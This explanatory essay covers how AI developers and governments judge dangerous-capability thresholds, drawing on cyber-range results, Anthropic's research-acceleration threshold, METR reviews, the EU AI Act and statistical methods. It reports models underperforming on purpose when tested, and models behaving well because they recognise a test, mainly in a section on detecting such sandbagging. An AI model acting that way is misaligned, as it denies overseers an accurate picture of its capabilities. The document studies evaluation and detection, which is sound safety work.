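AI companies and governments began judging which models were dangerous before anyone had general scales for measuring abilities or propensities. From 2023 they developed a separate practice in which evaluators test a model for specific dangerous capabilities, and the developer then decides whether the model has crossed a threshold.

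### What "Model evaluation for extreme risks" asked for

*Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) was an early and influential paper on testing AI models for dangerous capabilities. Its 21 authors included staff of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, and Shahar Avin of CSER. By "extreme" they meant harm on the scale of tens of thousands of deaths, hundreds of billions of dollars of damage, or comparable disruption of social and political order.

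"Model evaluation for extreme risks" (2023) recommends that evaluators test whether a model could cause extreme harm and whether it would tend to do so. It lists nine dangerous capabilities: cyberattack, deception, persuasion and manipulation, political strategy, acquiring weapons, long-range planning, building AI, knowing its own situation (for example, whether it is being tested), and spreading copies of itself.

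"Model evaluation for extreme risks" (2023) proposed, as a rule of thumb, treating a model as highly dangerous if its capabilities would be enough for extreme harm, assuming that someone misuses it or that it pursues harmful goals of its own. A well-behaved model can therefore count as dangerous. Its developer would need very strong controls against misuse and very strong evidence of good behaviour before releasing it. Worrying results could also lead the developer to pause training, tighten security or warn regulators.

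They wanted tests with a wide range of difficulty, so that evaluators could tell when a model was approaching a dangerous level. This is close to the psychometric idea of a demand scale, although they didn't propose one. They also wanted evaluators to bring out abilities that a model doesn't show by default. GPT-3 had existed for many months before researchers found that asking it to reason step by step greatly improved its performance, so earlier tests had underestimated it.

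Shevlane and colleagues called evaluation necessary but not sufficient. Evaluators may fail to imagine some route to catastrophe, a model may behave well because it recognises a test, and people may trust a good result too much. Publishing can also do harm, since someone could train a model on a set of dangerous test questions or reuse the prompts that drew out the best answers.

### The steps of a judgment

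A typical judgment now has five steps:

1. Threat model: describe how the harm would happen. For example, a criminal tells a model to shut down a hospital's network and leaves it to work alone.
2. Proxy tasks: choose tasks that need similar skills but can't hurt anyone, such as breaking into a simulated network.
3. Elicitation: try to get the model's best performance, with its safeguards off, good tools, a large budget and repeated attempts.
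4. Comparison: set the results beside what experts, novices or earlier models can do.
5. Decision: the developer decides, under its own policy, whether the model has crossed the threshold.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body founded in 2023, builds simulated networks, called cyber ranges, for the second step. Each is a chain of machines, services and vulnerabilities, and the model starts with some access to the network. The ranges AISI described earlier in 2026 had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off an alarm. One of them, "The Last Ones", has 32 steps. AISI reported that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts and completing an average of 22 steps. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

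The right way to summarise such results depends on the threat model. An average of 22 steps, about two thirds of the attack, can mislead because an attacker who gets stuck at step 22 has not taken over the network. If the attacker can fail and retry without consequence, a 30% success rate understates the risk, because five independent attempts would give an 83% chance of at least one success. If the first failure alerts the defenders, the 30% figure is more accurate.

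Because test results depend on elicitation, a success is stronger evidence than a failure. A genuine success proves that the model can do the task under those conditions, but a failure may only mean that the evaluator used poor tools or stopped too soon. This is why the institute plots progress on The Last Ones against the amount of text a model has processed, up to 100 million tokens. It is therefore harder for a developer to show that a model is below a threshold than to show that it has reached one.

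### OpenAI's "Critical" cyber rating

Under the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's policy on severe risks, a model reaches the "Critical" level for cybersecurity if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened, real-world critical systems without human help. It also reaches that level if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets from start to finish, given only a high-level goal.

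OpenAI first said it could not rule out that Astra, then unreleased, had reached this level. It later said in *Path to Astra* that further tests had persuaded it that Astra met the threshold, the first of its models to do so. OpenAI had delayed parts of Astra's development and release while it strengthened the safeguards.

Outside evidence followed on 1 December 2026, in AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). Zero Energy is the institute's hardest range. It has stronger security than The Last Ones, and its builders did not plant a way in. The run counts, times and costs below come from Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours*:

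| Model | Runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | none | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | all 11 that finished | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | all 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The institute spent five months designing, building and securing the range with the security firm SpecterOps, and the National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. This allows a kind of comparison with experts, since skilled people had tried to leave no easy route and the models still found one. They found it by forming hypotheses, running experiments and building or repairing their own tools, which the institute had not seen in its ranges before. The institute's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that it had expected the range to last much longer.

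The institute said the results support OpenAI's view that both Astra models are at the Critical level. However, Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that no security team was watching the network and that a setup error gave the model a head start. The institute had also switched off the models' cyber safeguards.

Switching off the safeguards was right for this purpose, because the threshold concerns what the model can do, and someone who stole the model or a determined user might get round them. The results are therefore weak evidence of what an ordinary customer could do with the public version. The setup error matters more, because nobody can tell from these runs how often the models would have succeeded without it. But if the error gave GPT-5.6 Sol the same head start, it can't explain the difference between the models.

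Twelve successes in 12 runs is strong evidence about this network. If the runs were independent and equally likely to succeed, a success rate below about 78% would produce 12 successes less than 5% of the time. But all 12 runs were on the same network, so they don't show how the success rate would change with a different layout, better monitoring or a defender who responds, and OpenAI's definition refers to hardened "targets" in the plural.

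Other tests used real products. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports the results of FrontierCyber, in which models look for unknown flaws in real software and hardware:

| FrontierCyber challenges | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

GPT-6 Astra was clearly the stronger model, but it did better on Hard challenges than on Medium ones, and GPT-5.6 Sol did about equally well on the three lowest difficulty levels. Either there were too few challenges to give stable percentages, or the labels don't match what models find difficult. Either way, an evaluator couldn't use the levels to predict which real systems Astra could break into.

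The first route to a Critical rating is finding flaws of every severity in many critical systems, and the second is carrying out a complete attack from a general goal. Zero Energy provides better evidence for the second than FrontierCyber does for the first. OpenAI's decision was still reasonable, because proving the first would require evaluators to attack many real critical systems, and treating a Critical model as safe would be a much worse mistake than adding unnecessary safeguards. The order of events also shows that OpenAI makes the decision. The institute tested a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November, but OpenAI had rated the model and launched it about two weeks before the institute published its findings.

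### Anthropic's threshold for faster AI research

Shevlane and colleagues included AI development in their list of dangerous capabilities because a model that can build other models might make every other risk arrive sooner. Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for this capability, which applies if AI is greatly speeding up the company's progress or the company expects it to.

No simulated network can test for that. Anthropic has relied on task-based tests, surveys of its staff and measures of how fast its models improve. METR, a non-profit organisation in Berkeley that tests frontier models, has reviewed the company's reasoning three times in 2026. (Under its earlier name, ARC Evals, the same group tested whether GPT-4 could spread copies of itself.)

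In May, METR (2026) said that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion. METR considered a survey of how staff used the model weak evidence because of its sample size and the wording and coarseness of its questions. METR's research had also found that people answer such questions inaccurately. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the best task-based tests had saturated by August, so they could no longer show whether a newer model was better.

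In its public report that month, Anthropic acknowledged a significant speed-up from AI but put it below a factor of 2. In the private version, according to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), Anthropic put its central estimate just below 2 and considered it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the reviewers agreed that the catastrophic risks from the models of mid-July were low, but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

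METR also spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's research from the inside, from August to October. Its staff interviewed about fifteen employees and saw internal data on benchmarks, computing power and AI use. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Much of the public case rests on AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives these estimates of the growth in AECI scores since October 2025, relative to the earlier rate:

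| Calculation | Factor |
| --- | --- |
| Main estimate | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other reasonable choices in the analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 |

Depending on the method, the estimate can range from hardly any acceleration to nearly three times the old pace. METR suggests the lower figure for all developers could mean that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or that its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

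The factor also assumes that a point near the top of the index represents as much progress as a point lower down. Suppose the index rose by 10 points in one year and 19 in the next, giving a factor of 1.9. If each of the later points represented only two thirds as much real progress, the factor would be 1.3. Changing the index's zero or unit would not affect the factor, because both periods are measured on the same index.

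Estimating how much of the speed-up comes from AI also requires judgment. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR tentatively attributes about 80% of it to AI and is confident that faster growth in computing power for training was not the explanation. If 80% of the extra speed came from AI, a total factor of 1.9 would shrink to about 1.7 for AI alone. A company that tests itself against a factor of 2 therefore has to specify whether it means the total speed-up or only the part due to AI.

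Outsiders can't settle whether Anthropic has crossed its threshold of "dramatic acceleration", because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR's assessors found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers (METR, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, 2026). The assessors say that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. Ajeya Cotra, who also works at METR, went further than the official review and wrote that Anthropic seemed to have crossed the threshold already (quoted in Mowshowitz, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, 2026).

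On 10 November, five days after METR published, Anthropic declared the threshold met. The declaration appeared in an amended S-1, the filing a company makes with US regulators before it sells shares to the public. Anthropic said it was relying on what it expected from future models and on its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models.

This is a cautious way to use a threshold, because safeguards take time to build and a company that waits for an undisputed measurement may not have them ready in time. But it also let Anthropic accept the consequences without saying whether METR's staff were right about its current models. A forecast about unreleased models is harder for outsiders to check than a test result, and the company could just as freely have forecast slower progress and treated the threshold as uncrossed.

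### The Cambridge diagnosis

Burden's 2024 paper gives a general account of why dangerous-capability thresholds are difficult to judge. It treats every evaluation as a prediction. When evaluators call a system fit for use, they predict that it will behave acceptably in situations they have not tested. Burden argues that they seldom state that prediction or check whether the test can support it.

Testing more situations soon becomes impractical. If five features of a network affect an attack and evaluators want to try four settings of each, they need 1,024 networks to test every combination. With ten features, they need about a million. The problem is worse for general-purpose models because users can combine tasks however they like. Burden gives the harmless example of asking a model to solve a maths problem as a Latin poem, but nobody can know in advance which new combination will produce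 an unsafe response.

A test can also fail to carry over to a new subject or setting. A dog would score zero on a written intelligence test, but only because it can't read, and tests made for people can mislead in the same way when given to AI systems. Laboratory results may also not hold in the real world. Zero Energy largely avoids the first problem, since breaking into a network is itself the feared behaviour, but it is more exposed to the second, because a real company has staff who might notice the intruder.

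Burden worries particularly about false confidence that a harmful characteristic is absent. That risk was greater with Anthropic's research threshold than with OpenAI's cyber rating. A saturated test or a poorly worded survey can't rule out that AI is speeding up research. The Astra models' successes on Zero Energy, whatever their limits, are positive evidence of a capability.

Burden, Tešić and colleagues (2025), in *Paradigms of AI Evaluation*, tried to explain how the field had come to have such different methods. They collected more than 125 papers and coded each by its goals, methods and research culture, such as whether it reports raw scores or inferred abilities, and whether its authors want to compare systems, understand them or give assurance that they are safe. They identified six paradigms:

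- benchmarking, which compares systems on standard tests
- "evals", which look for unsafe behaviour and dangerous capabilities
- construct-oriented evaluation, which infers hidden properties such as abilities
- exploratory evaluation
- studies of real-world impact
- TEVV (test, evaluation, verification and validation), which comes from engineering

The dangerous-capability tests belong to the evals paradigm, while the Cambridge group's ability scales belong to the construct-oriented paradigm. Burden and colleagues say that researchers in different paradigms often work in isolation, overlook one another's results and use the same words for different things. A regulator may ask for a "capability evaluation" to find out whether a model is safe to release, while a business may ask for one to find out whether the model can do a certain job.

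The two traditions also summarise their results differently. People who run evals usually report extremes, such as the worst response that a red team could provoke. The alternative is to describe how behaviour changes with some feature of the task, as a characteristic curve does. For misuse, an interest in extremes makes sense, because an attacker will choose whichever prompt or target works best. But an extreme result gives little guidance about the next target. (Whether ability scales could do better for dangerous capabilities is a separate matter.)

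The map's four authors all work at the Leverhulme Centre, so they were partly classifying their own research. They chose papers for variety and favoured those from the previous five years, so the number of papers in each group doesn't show how common that approach is. They describe the paradigms as their own attempt to structure the field, not as fixed categories.

The separation was also incomplete, since Avin helped write the 2019 survey of safety-relevant characteristics with Hernández-Orallo and others, four years before joining Shevlane and colleagues. Shevlane and colleagues asked for tests with a wide range of difficulty, which shows that the founders of the evals tradition understood the problem with a single pass or fail. The results from FrontierCyber suggest that such a range helps only if the difficulty levels reflect how hard the tasks are for models.

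### Consortium and EU work

Some of the group, including Burden and Hernández-Orallo, had already proposed an institution to coordinate the testing in *An International Consortium for Evaluations of Societal-Scale Risks from Advanced AI* (2023), a paper led by Ross Gruetzemacher. They complained that there were too few kinds of evaluator, that evaluators directed their effort poorly and that companies had perverse incentives. Their consortium would bring developers and independent evaluators together and help coordinate the response to alarming results. Anthropic's threshold illustrates the problem they had in mind, because METR saw far more than the public did, but Anthropic controlled what METR could publish and made the decision itself.

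European law takes part of the decision away from developers. Under the EU's AI Act, developers have extra duties if their general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities", and the Act presumes that a model has these capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 operations. This threshold is easy to check, but it measures computation rather than capability. The Act also lets the European Commission consider other evidence, including evaluations of a model's capabilities and the number of tasks it can do without further training, which is a rough measure of generality.

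Burden and colleagues point out that the EU AI Act uses "evaluation" in two senses. Evaluators must first measure a model's capabilities to decide whether the extra duties apply. If they do, the developer must evaluate the model again to identify and reduce systemic risks. Deciding whether the duties apply requires a capability measure that is comparable across models, which is hard to get from the worst example a red team finds. Identifying risks requires a search for things that could go wrong, because an average score could miss them.

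Under the EU AI Act, the scientific panel on which Hernández-Orallo sits helps the EU AI Office develop methods for evaluating capabilities, advises on which models to classify as posing systemic risk, and can alert the Office to such risks. The Commission makes the final decisions, so his membership means the Cambridge group's ideas can be heard, not that the Commission has adopted them.

The group's policy work also covers proportionality in risk evaluations, the subject of a 2026 paper in Science. In EU law, a measure is proportionate if it imposes no greater burden than its aim requires. Much of the burden of an AI test is building it. A single run on the Zero Energy range cost a few hundred dollars, but the range took five months to build, and the first Astra models to attempt it solved it. A regulator could hardly demand a new range like that for every model. It could ask for cheap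 tests first and reserve expensive ones for models that do well on the cheap ones, provided the cheap tests are good enough to detect a dangerous model.

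## Whether these methods can support a threshold judgment

Ability profiles and success predictors could help evaluators choose and interpret tests of dangerous capabilities, but no company or government appears to have used them to decide that a model has crossed a threshold. Zhou and colleagues say in the Nature supplement that their work is purely about capabilities, and that adding "safety" demands is a direction for future research. The methods also describe how often a system succeeds, while someone planning an attack may need it to succeed only once.

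### The case for profiles

Advocates of the general scales argue that a model's profile shows which ability it lacks. Suppose experts rate a feared task at level 5 for applied-science knowledge, level 4 for logical reasoning and level 5 for knowing what one knows. A model with abilities of 5.5, 5 and 3 on those scales would probably fail because it misjudges its own knowledge. The developer could then track that ability in the next model instead of waiting until a model can do the whole task.

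Demand ratings could also show what a dangerous-capability test measures. A cyber or biology benchmark may require only knowledge, or it may also require the model to plan and carry out a long task. A high score on a test that requires only knowledge is weak evidence that a model could guide someone through an attack.

The most attractive claim is that these methods could assess tasks that are too dangerous or costly to run, because an annotator can rate a task just by reading it. A government could rate a written plan for an attack on a power station, then compare the ratings with models' profiles from harmless questions. Zhou and colleagues also suggest using predictors to define "safety operating areas", where users can rely on a system, and to reject requests that are predicted to lead to harm.

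Open Philanthropy, which funds AI safety research, issued a call for proposals with an April 2025 deadline. It asked whether evaluators can break dangerous capabilities into components and track them separately, and whether cheap tests could show when to run expensive ones. Profiles are a plausible answer to both questions, but using a profile to make the threshold decision itself would require much more.

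### One success in many tries

Suppose a model with an ability of 4.3, and so an even chance of success at demand level 4.3, attempts a harmful task at level 8. If its curve has a slope of 1, the chance of success on one try is

1 / (1 + exp(8 − 4.3)) ≈ 2.4%

and the chance of at least one success in 100 independent tries is

1 − (1 − 0.024)^100 ≈ 91%

This model would fall far below a policy threshold set at an ability of 8. The tries might also be affordable. AISI recommends considering the cost per success, which is the total cost of all tries divided by the number of successes. At 2.4% per try, a success takes about 41 tries on average. If each try cost $168, the median for GPT-6.2 Astra on the Zero Energy range, a success would cost about $7,000 on average.

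A short test could easily miss this. The model would fail 30 times in a row 48% of the time. If evaluators see no success in 30 tries, the highest true rate they can't exclude with 95% confidence is the p that solves

(1 − p)^30 = 0.05

which is about 9.5%. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) warns that the usual estimate of success over repeated tries is zero in this case and that its estimated standard error is zero too, so a careless report would present the result as certain.

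Ruling out a rare success by testing alone takes many trials. To keep the chance of any success in 100 tries below 10%, the rate per try must be below about 0.1%. Evaluators would need roughly 2,840 failures in a row to show that with 95% confidence. Apollo Research's *We Need A 'Science of Evals'* (2024) gave a stricter example: a mature field should be able to show that a bad outcome is less likely than 1 in 10,000 under normal use. That would take about 30,000 trials without one bad outcome.

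Defenders of the scales can reasonably reply that the 50% level is only a convention. The same curve gives the demand level for any success rate, and this model's chance of success falls to 1% at level 8.9. A regulator could set the threshold there instead. The curve also uses the model's results on easier tasks, so it can give an estimate for a hard task that the model failed in all 30 tries. But the policy would have to specify the statistical method because, as *Position* (2025) points out, an ability of this kind is a parameter of the chosen statistical model and differs from measured accuracy.

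The 91% also assumes that repeated tries are independent and that every task at level 8 is equally hard for the model. Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, work with the average of 1 − (1 − p)^k over all tasks, where p is the chance of solving a particular task on one try and k is the number of tries. The same 2.4% average can then have very different consequences:

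| Tasks at demand level 8 | 100 tries at one task | One try at each of 100 tasks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The chance is 2.4% on every task | 91% | 91% |
| The chance varies, with a correlation of 0.1 between tries at the same task | 43% | 91% |
| The model always solves 2.4% of tasks and never solves the rest | 2.4% | 91% |

Real results show a lot of this variation. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reanalysed the results of 26 AI systems on 228 software tasks. When a system attempted the same task several times, all its runs agreed in 83% of cases, whereas independent runs would have agreed in about 60%. An attacker with one fixed target therefore gains less from repeated attempts than the simple calculation suggests. An attacker who can choose among 100 networks still has a 91% chance of getting into at least one.

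Kazdan and colleagues use a small number of tries to estimate how p varies across tasks, then predict success over many more tries. Their predictions were more accurate than those of earlier methods. They also recommend spending most of the test budget on the hardest tasks, because tasks with a very low chance of success largely determine how success grows with more tries. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) found many such tasks among both mathematics problems and harmful requests. These methods assume that each try is independent of the others, so they would underestimate an attacker who learns from failure.

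### Above the hardest tested level

Because the current questions stop at level 5, the figure for level 8 depends heavily on the slope of the curve, as four versions of the same model show:

| Slope | Success at level 5 | Success at level 8 | At least one success in 100 tries at level 8 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.8 | 36% | 4.9% | 99% |
| 1.0 | 33% | 2.4% | 91% |
| 1.2 | 30% | 1.2% | 69% |
| 2.0 | 20% | 0.06% | 6% |

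Evaluators would need many questions at level 5 to tell 33% from 30%, yet that difference changes the final figure from 91% to 69%. An error in the task's rating can matter just as much. With a slope of 1, the chance of at least one success is about 60% if the task is really at level 9 and over 99% if it is at level 7. GPT-4o's ratings could often be a level off even on ordinary questions, and nobody has shown that annotators can rate an attack plan more accurately.

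The proposed rubrics for levels 5 to 10+ would help only if evaluators could also find tasks at those levels that are safe to run. Otherwise, the ratings would still be unchecked at the levels where the threshold lies.

### Long chains, tools and teams

A harmful project usually has many steps. *ABC-Bench* (2026), a biosecurity benchmark for AI agents, recommends choosing tasks that match the steps of a pathway to harm, so that evaluators can estimate a model's chance of completing the whole pathway. The simplest method is to multiply the chances of passing each step, but the result can be badly wrong. If an attack has 32 steps and the model passes each 95% of the time, multiplying gives a 19% chance of completing the attack. If the model can notice a failure and retry that step once, the chance rises to 92%.

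The ability to recover from mistakes therefore matters as much as skill at the individual steps, but the general scales don't yet measure it. Open Philanthropy asks that a high score on a dangerous-capability test require the model to find the necessary steps and link them without help, and a profile based on separate exam questions can't show whether a model can do this.

*Cybersecurity AI* (2025) shows how quickly success rates can fall from one stage of an attack to the next. In contests where AI agents attacked and defended computers, the 95% interval for the success rate was 17% to 43% for gaining initial access, 6% to 26% for capturing a flag (a hidden piece of text) as an ordinary user, and 0.4% to 11% for capturing one with full control of the machine. These intervals fit 13, 6 and 1 successes in 46 attempts. Lack of time caused part of the decline, so the figures don't show that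 the agents lacked the skill for the last stage.

Tools can also remove a weakness that a profile shows. For example, Prunty and colleagues describe a monitor that keeps track of events in the background, which in effect gives a model object permanence. They warn that their profiles describe base models in isolation, and that their benchmarks contain too little long-range planning and tool use. A developer who declared a model safe because it scored low on one ability could be wrong once a user connected it to a tool that made up for that weakness.

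Prunty and colleagues reply that this is a limitation of today's benchmarks, and that evaluators can add agent tasks when good ones exist. In principle, an evaluator can profile a model and its tools as a single system. The result would apply only to that combination, and attackers can assemble new combinations faster than evaluators can test them.

Threshold judgments are harder to make for teams of agents. A team can divide the work among its strongest members or try many approaches at once, but one member's mistake can also spread to the others. No one appears to have published a general-scales profile of a team, so there is no tested rule for predicting a team's abilities from those of its members.

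### Errors in rare cases

A predictor can be well calibrated on average and still be wrong on the requests that matter. Suppose it makes 10,000 forecasts and is accurate on all but 100 hazardous requests, for which it forecasts 5% success when the true rate is 50%. Suppose it also forecasts 5%, correctly, for 900 ordinary requests. Together, these 1,000 requests succeed 9.5% of the time, 4.5 percentage points above the forecast. Averaged over all 10,000 forecasts, the calibration error is only 0.0045, which is lower than any of the published assessors achieved.

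Evaluators can check the hazardous requests separately, or use a validity envelope that limits the prediction error in the region where they rely on the system. That is the right response, but it needs enough hazardous test cases, and 30 would leave the same uncertainty as before. Evaluators should also report underestimates separately, since an average counts an underestimate as no worse than an overestimate.

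### Models that underperform when tested

Any of these measurements will be too low if a model does worse on a test than it could. Item response theory offers some ways to detect this, and *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* tested them. Two of the paper's four authors, including Voudouris, work at the UK AI Security Institute.

One check, person-fit, looks for improbable answer patterns, such as failures on easy items and successes on hard ones. Another check compares a model's current ability estimate with an earlier one. The experimenters told models that they were being evaluated and should be as cautious as possible, either throughout the test, in one category of harm, or only when a trigger phrase appeared. They set person-fit to wrongly flag 10% of ordinary models.

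| Instructed behaviour | Caught by person-fit | Caught by either check |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cautious in one category | 90% | 94–97% |
| Cautious after a trigger phrase | 97% | 94–97% |
| Cautious throughout | 35% | 94–97% |

The last column gives the reported range for all three behaviours. Its small overlap with the second column is presumably due to rounding or to which runs were included. Person-fit often misses a model that holds back evenly, because such a model looks like an ordinary one with a different ability. The comparison with an earlier estimate detected 84% of these runs.

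The checks would be less useful for a threshold decision on a new model, which has no earlier estimate for comparison. The models in the experiment were also following a simple prompt, on a test of refusing harmful requests. According to the paper, its experiments don't show that the checks would catch a model trained to evade them. If one model in 20 selectively held back and person-fit caught 90% of those, about two thirds of its flags would be false alarms. A flag is a good reason to test a model further, but the lack of one is only weak evidence that the model isn't holding back.

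### Uses on cyber and biology tests

There is little direct evidence from dangerous tasks, and none of it comes from applying the general scales to cyberattacks, biological weapons or AI research. The closest work uses item response theory.

In cybersecurity, *CWE-bench* (2026), a benchmark that emphasises defence, fitted the one-parameter model to results from 11 agents that each attempted 250 tasks four times. On the task of median difficulty, the predicted chance of success was 77% for the top group of agents, 61% for the middle group and 42% for the lowest. Sixty-six tasks (95% interval 48 to 78) had an estimated difficulty above the strongest agent's ability.

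This method puts agents and tasks on one scale, as a threshold would require. But "above the agent's ability" only means that the agent's success rate is below one half, so an attacker who can retry could still succeed. The ability estimates also rank the agents in the same order as their plain success rates. If no agent ever solved a task, the results can show that it is harder than the others, but not by how much.

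In *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory*, Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues (2026) analysed 29 models' answers to 1,273 multiple-choice questions from WMDP-Bio, which tests knowledge related to biological weapons. They counted a wrong answer as safe, so a model's "safety ability" on this test is largely ignorance of biology. A few questions provided most of the information about this ability. The researchers aimed to rank models with fewer questions, which could reduce the resources needed for frequent testing. But a ranking doesn't show whether the most knowledgeable model could help someone make a weapon.

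AISI uses related statistics in *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025), its framework for analysing results that have several layers, such as repeated runs within tasks and tasks within categories. The framework estimates uncertainty at each layer and, AISI reports, avoids errors that standard tests can make when benchmarks differ in size. This could prevent a developer from overinterpreting a few runs, but the framework doesn't rate what the tasks demand or determine how much capability is dangerous.

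### Forecasts checked against outcomes

The best test of forecasting rare harm concerns whether a model will give a dangerous answer, not whether it could carry out a dangerous project. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) generated up to 100,000 queries about each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances and estimated the probability that each query would produce a harmful answer from a Claude model. They then used 100 to 1,000 of the queries to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others.

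The method fits a line to the ten most dangerous test queries and extends it. Suppose the probability of a harmful answer is 0.1% for the query at the top 1% mark and 1% for the query at the top 0.1% mark. The natural logarithm of the probability has then shrunk in magnitude by a third, from −6.9 to −4.6. If it shrinks by another third with each further tenfold increase in queries, the most dangerous query in 10,000 should have a probability of about 4.6%, and the most dangerous in 100,000 about 13%.

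The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true figure 72% of the time. They were too low 34% of the time, while a simpler method that used the whole distribution was too low 72% of the time. These results are encouraging because the method forecasts extreme cases directly, which ability curves do not. But some forecasts missed by far more than a factor of ten. The method also assumes that later queries come from the same source as the test queries, and a determined attacker would look for different ones.

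Forecasts of capability growth have done worse. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that in November 2025 the institute estimated that the length of cyber tasks models can complete was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026 the estimate was 4.7 months, and Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends. Over six months, task length would grow by a factor of 1.7 at the November rate and 2.4 at the February rate. AISI cautions that its trend line is not a prediction and says the evidence doesn't show when AI will reach any particular threshold.

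### Time horizons

Those estimates use time horizons, the main alternative to demand scales. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), METR's original paper on the method, describes it as an inversion of item response theory. METR measures how long skilled people take to do each task and uses that time to predict AI success, whereas item response theory infers difficulty from the results. A model's time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time, which is about 4 minutes for GPT-4.

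This resembles an ability on the general scales, but it uses human time instead of demand ratings. It has two advantages for threshold judgments. Officials can understand "tasks that take an expert three hours" without a rubric, and the tests have agents do whole tasks with tools.

Evaluators have already applied time horizons to cyberattacks. Peters (2025), in *extending cyber task horizons*, reported a 50% horizon of 6 minutes for the best models of June 2025, with a doubling time of about 5 months. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 452*, reports that the security research firm Lyptus Research later had ten professionals calibrate the times for 291 tasks and found a horizon of 3.2 hours for the best models. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* puts the doubling time since 2024 at 5.7 months.

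At Peters's rate, 6 minutes would have grown to only about 24 minutes by April 2026. The gap is too large to attribute to progress alone, since the two studies used different tasks and test conditions. Anyone setting a threshold in hours would therefore also have to specify the tasks, tools and budget.

Time horizons share several weaknesses with ability scales. AISI reports the horizon at an 80% success rate, which is even further from showing whether a model could succeed once by luck. Only six of its tasks take experts eight hours or more. Even with a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task, Mythos Preview solved all six every time, and GPT-5.5 solved five every time. Without the limit, success rates were too high for AISI to calculate a horizon.

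Human time is also an uneven measure of difficulty for AI. Nguyen and Fithian found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes were about equally hard for AI systems. A model whose time horizon grows from 3 minutes to 30 has therefore made much less progress than one whose horizon grows from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both grew tenfold. They also see no reason to expect longer tasks to follow the pattern of existing ones, and they cite studies in which human time predicted AI success poorly outside software, such as in understanding video.

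Their remedy is to plot each task's estimated difficulty for AI against its human time and look for flat or steep stretches. Evaluators could do the same with demand levels, to check whether a step from level 3 to 4 adds as much difficulty as a step from 4 to 5. They could also apply both human time and demand levels to one set of cyber tasks and see which better predicts success on new ones. That comparison would show more about how useful the general scales are for security than another test on exam questions.

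### Trials with people

Many misuse thresholds concern how much a model helps a person. The direct way to measure this is to give some people the model and compare them with others who don't have it. In *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*, which the research organisation RAND published in May, Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues (2026) explain that little is known about how AI changes the risk from attackers below expert level. An ability profile can't measure that change, because a capable model may still give instructions that a beginner can't follow.

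Such trials are slow, and models can change before the results are useful. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* reports that both novices and people with technical backgrounds found the harder hacking challenges very difficult when given eight hours and the leading chatbots of August 2025. People without cyber expertise can now solve all of those challenges with newer AI agents. A regulator who relied on the trial would have had accurate information about outdated chatbots.

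Profiles could help a regulator decide when to repeat a trial. If a new model scored clearly higher on the abilities that limited participants in the previous trial, the regulator could stop relying on that trial's reassuring result. Researchers would need to record why participants failed and profile the model with the same tools the participants used. A large rise in the profile would justify the cost of a new trial. A small rise would be weaker grounds for skipping one, because the agents that made RAND's trial outdated differed from the chatbots in their tools as well as their underlying models.
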